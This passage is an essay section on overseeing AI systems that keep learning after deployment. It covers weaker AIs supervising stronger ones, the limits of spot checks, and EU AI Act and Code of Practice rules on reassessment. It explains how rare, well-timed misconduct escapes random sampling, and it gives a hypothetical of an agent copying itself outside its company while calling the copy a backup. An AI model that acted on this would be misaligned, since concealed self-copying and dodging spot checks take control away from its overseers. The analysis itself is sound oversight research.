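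The Initiative also proposes requiring a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A limit on changes to the weights could easily have missed the fragile Llama's failure, because its weights were only one small step away from those of a model that passed. A limit on changes in behaviour would catch it only if someone tested the behaviour that had changed.

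### Whether a weaker AI can oversee a learner

Testing and interpretability take a lot of skilled work, so developers may hand some of it to other AIs. In amplified oversight, trusted, weaker AIs help to supervise a stronger, untrusted one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes is sceptical of this approach, partly because he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. He was willing to trust language models but didn't think they were competent enough to make a huge difference. They have improved a lot since he wrote that in 2025, which weakens this part of his case.

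Byrnes's more lasting objection concerns spot checks. The usual hope is that a weaker overseer can do what the stronger system does, only more slowly, so it has time to check perhaps 0.1% of the decisions. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company. Each decision depends on everything the AI has learned about the business. An overseer that sees one decision in isolation can't tell whether it is good without redoing the project up to that point, so checking 0.1% of the decisions would be hardly any easier than checking them all.

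Suppose the AI has made 100,000 decisions, and an overseer that knows the business needs six minutes to check one. Checking a sample of 100 would take 10 hours. If the overseer first had to learn the business by repeating six months of full-time work, it would need about 1,000 hours more.

The best reply is that learning what someone else has discovered is usually much faster than discovering it. In Byrnes's own video game example, a player who first watches a friend needs five minutes instead of an hour. At that rate, the overseer could catch up in about 83 hours. A company is more complicated than a game, but new executives take over companies without redoing the work that built them. Many checks need even less background. An accountant can find a forged invoice without being able to run the business, and a proof checker can verify a proof without any information about its purpose.

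This reply works well for theft, forgery and false statements about checkable facts, but less well for strategy, where the overseer would depend on explanations from the system it was checking. An agent trying to place a second copy of itself outside the company could present it as a sensible backup, and the overseer would have to know the business well enough to see that the company didn't need one.

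An overseer could instead follow the project from the first day and never have to catch up. This might take nearly as much computing power as the project itself, and Byrnes thinks the work would gradually corrupt the overseer. If new ideas can change the stronger system's goals, they can also change the overseer's, because it has to learn the same ideas to do its job. Developers could replace it every month with a fresh copy, but each replacement would need a briefing. They would have to choose between an overseer that might not understand the work and one whose values might have drifted. Byrnes has no experiment showing that overseers drift in this way, and nobody has shown that they don't.

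Small random samples can also miss rare misconduct, however good the overseer is. If 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. If only 10 were harmful, the chance would be about 1%. Spot checks can therefore reveal frequent misconduct, but they would probably miss an agent that saved its misconduct for a few important occasions. To catch it, overseers would need to check the riskiest decisions, and identifying those again takes some understanding of the work.

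### Whether the rules require a new assessment

European rules require a new assessment after some changes, but they are unclear about a system that changes all the time. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have it assessed again if a change might affect its compliance or if its purpose changes. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, makes an exception for systems that keep learning, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The binding rule, *Article 43(4)*, also requires the provider to describe those changes in the technical documentation.

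The exception suits a system that adjusts a few settings within known limits. A brain-like AGI would invent ideas that nobody predicted, so its provider could hardly determine the changes in advance. On a plain reading, the exception would not cover it, so the provider would need a new assessment after every substantial change. The Act gives no obvious way to tell when a substantial change has occurred in a system that changes slightly every minute.

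Even ordinary updates are hard to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes an employer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. In another example, a provider makes a planned update to a hospital system that rates the risk of surgery. A second system uses those ratings to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient, and it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Updates to general-purpose systems are harder still to classify, because there is usually no original assessment to compare them with.

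These rules are not yet in force. According to CERRE, lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements until late 2027 or 2028, and guidelines on substantial changes were still to come in June. The EU adopted the amendments in July (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, which could cover some of the learning that companies keep in-house.

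For the most powerful general-purpose models, companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to repeat their full risk assessment if a model's abilities or tendencies change materially. If they deliberately change a released model, they must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For other changes, they have a "reasonable amount of time" after they learn of the problem. They must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

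The code doesn't specify whether an agent's own learning counts as a deliberate change by the company that released it. If it does, the company would have to complete an assessment before each material update reached a customer, which would rule out the strongest form of learning on the job. If it doesn't, the company could assess the agent after the change. The code also calls for lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as after a set time or amount of training, which could partly fill the gap in testing.

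Companies' own safety policies have a similar weakness. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that they rely on tests of whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. An agent that learned quickly could pass that level between tests. Its developers would have to decide how often to test based on how fast it could learn, which they might not know until they had let it learn.
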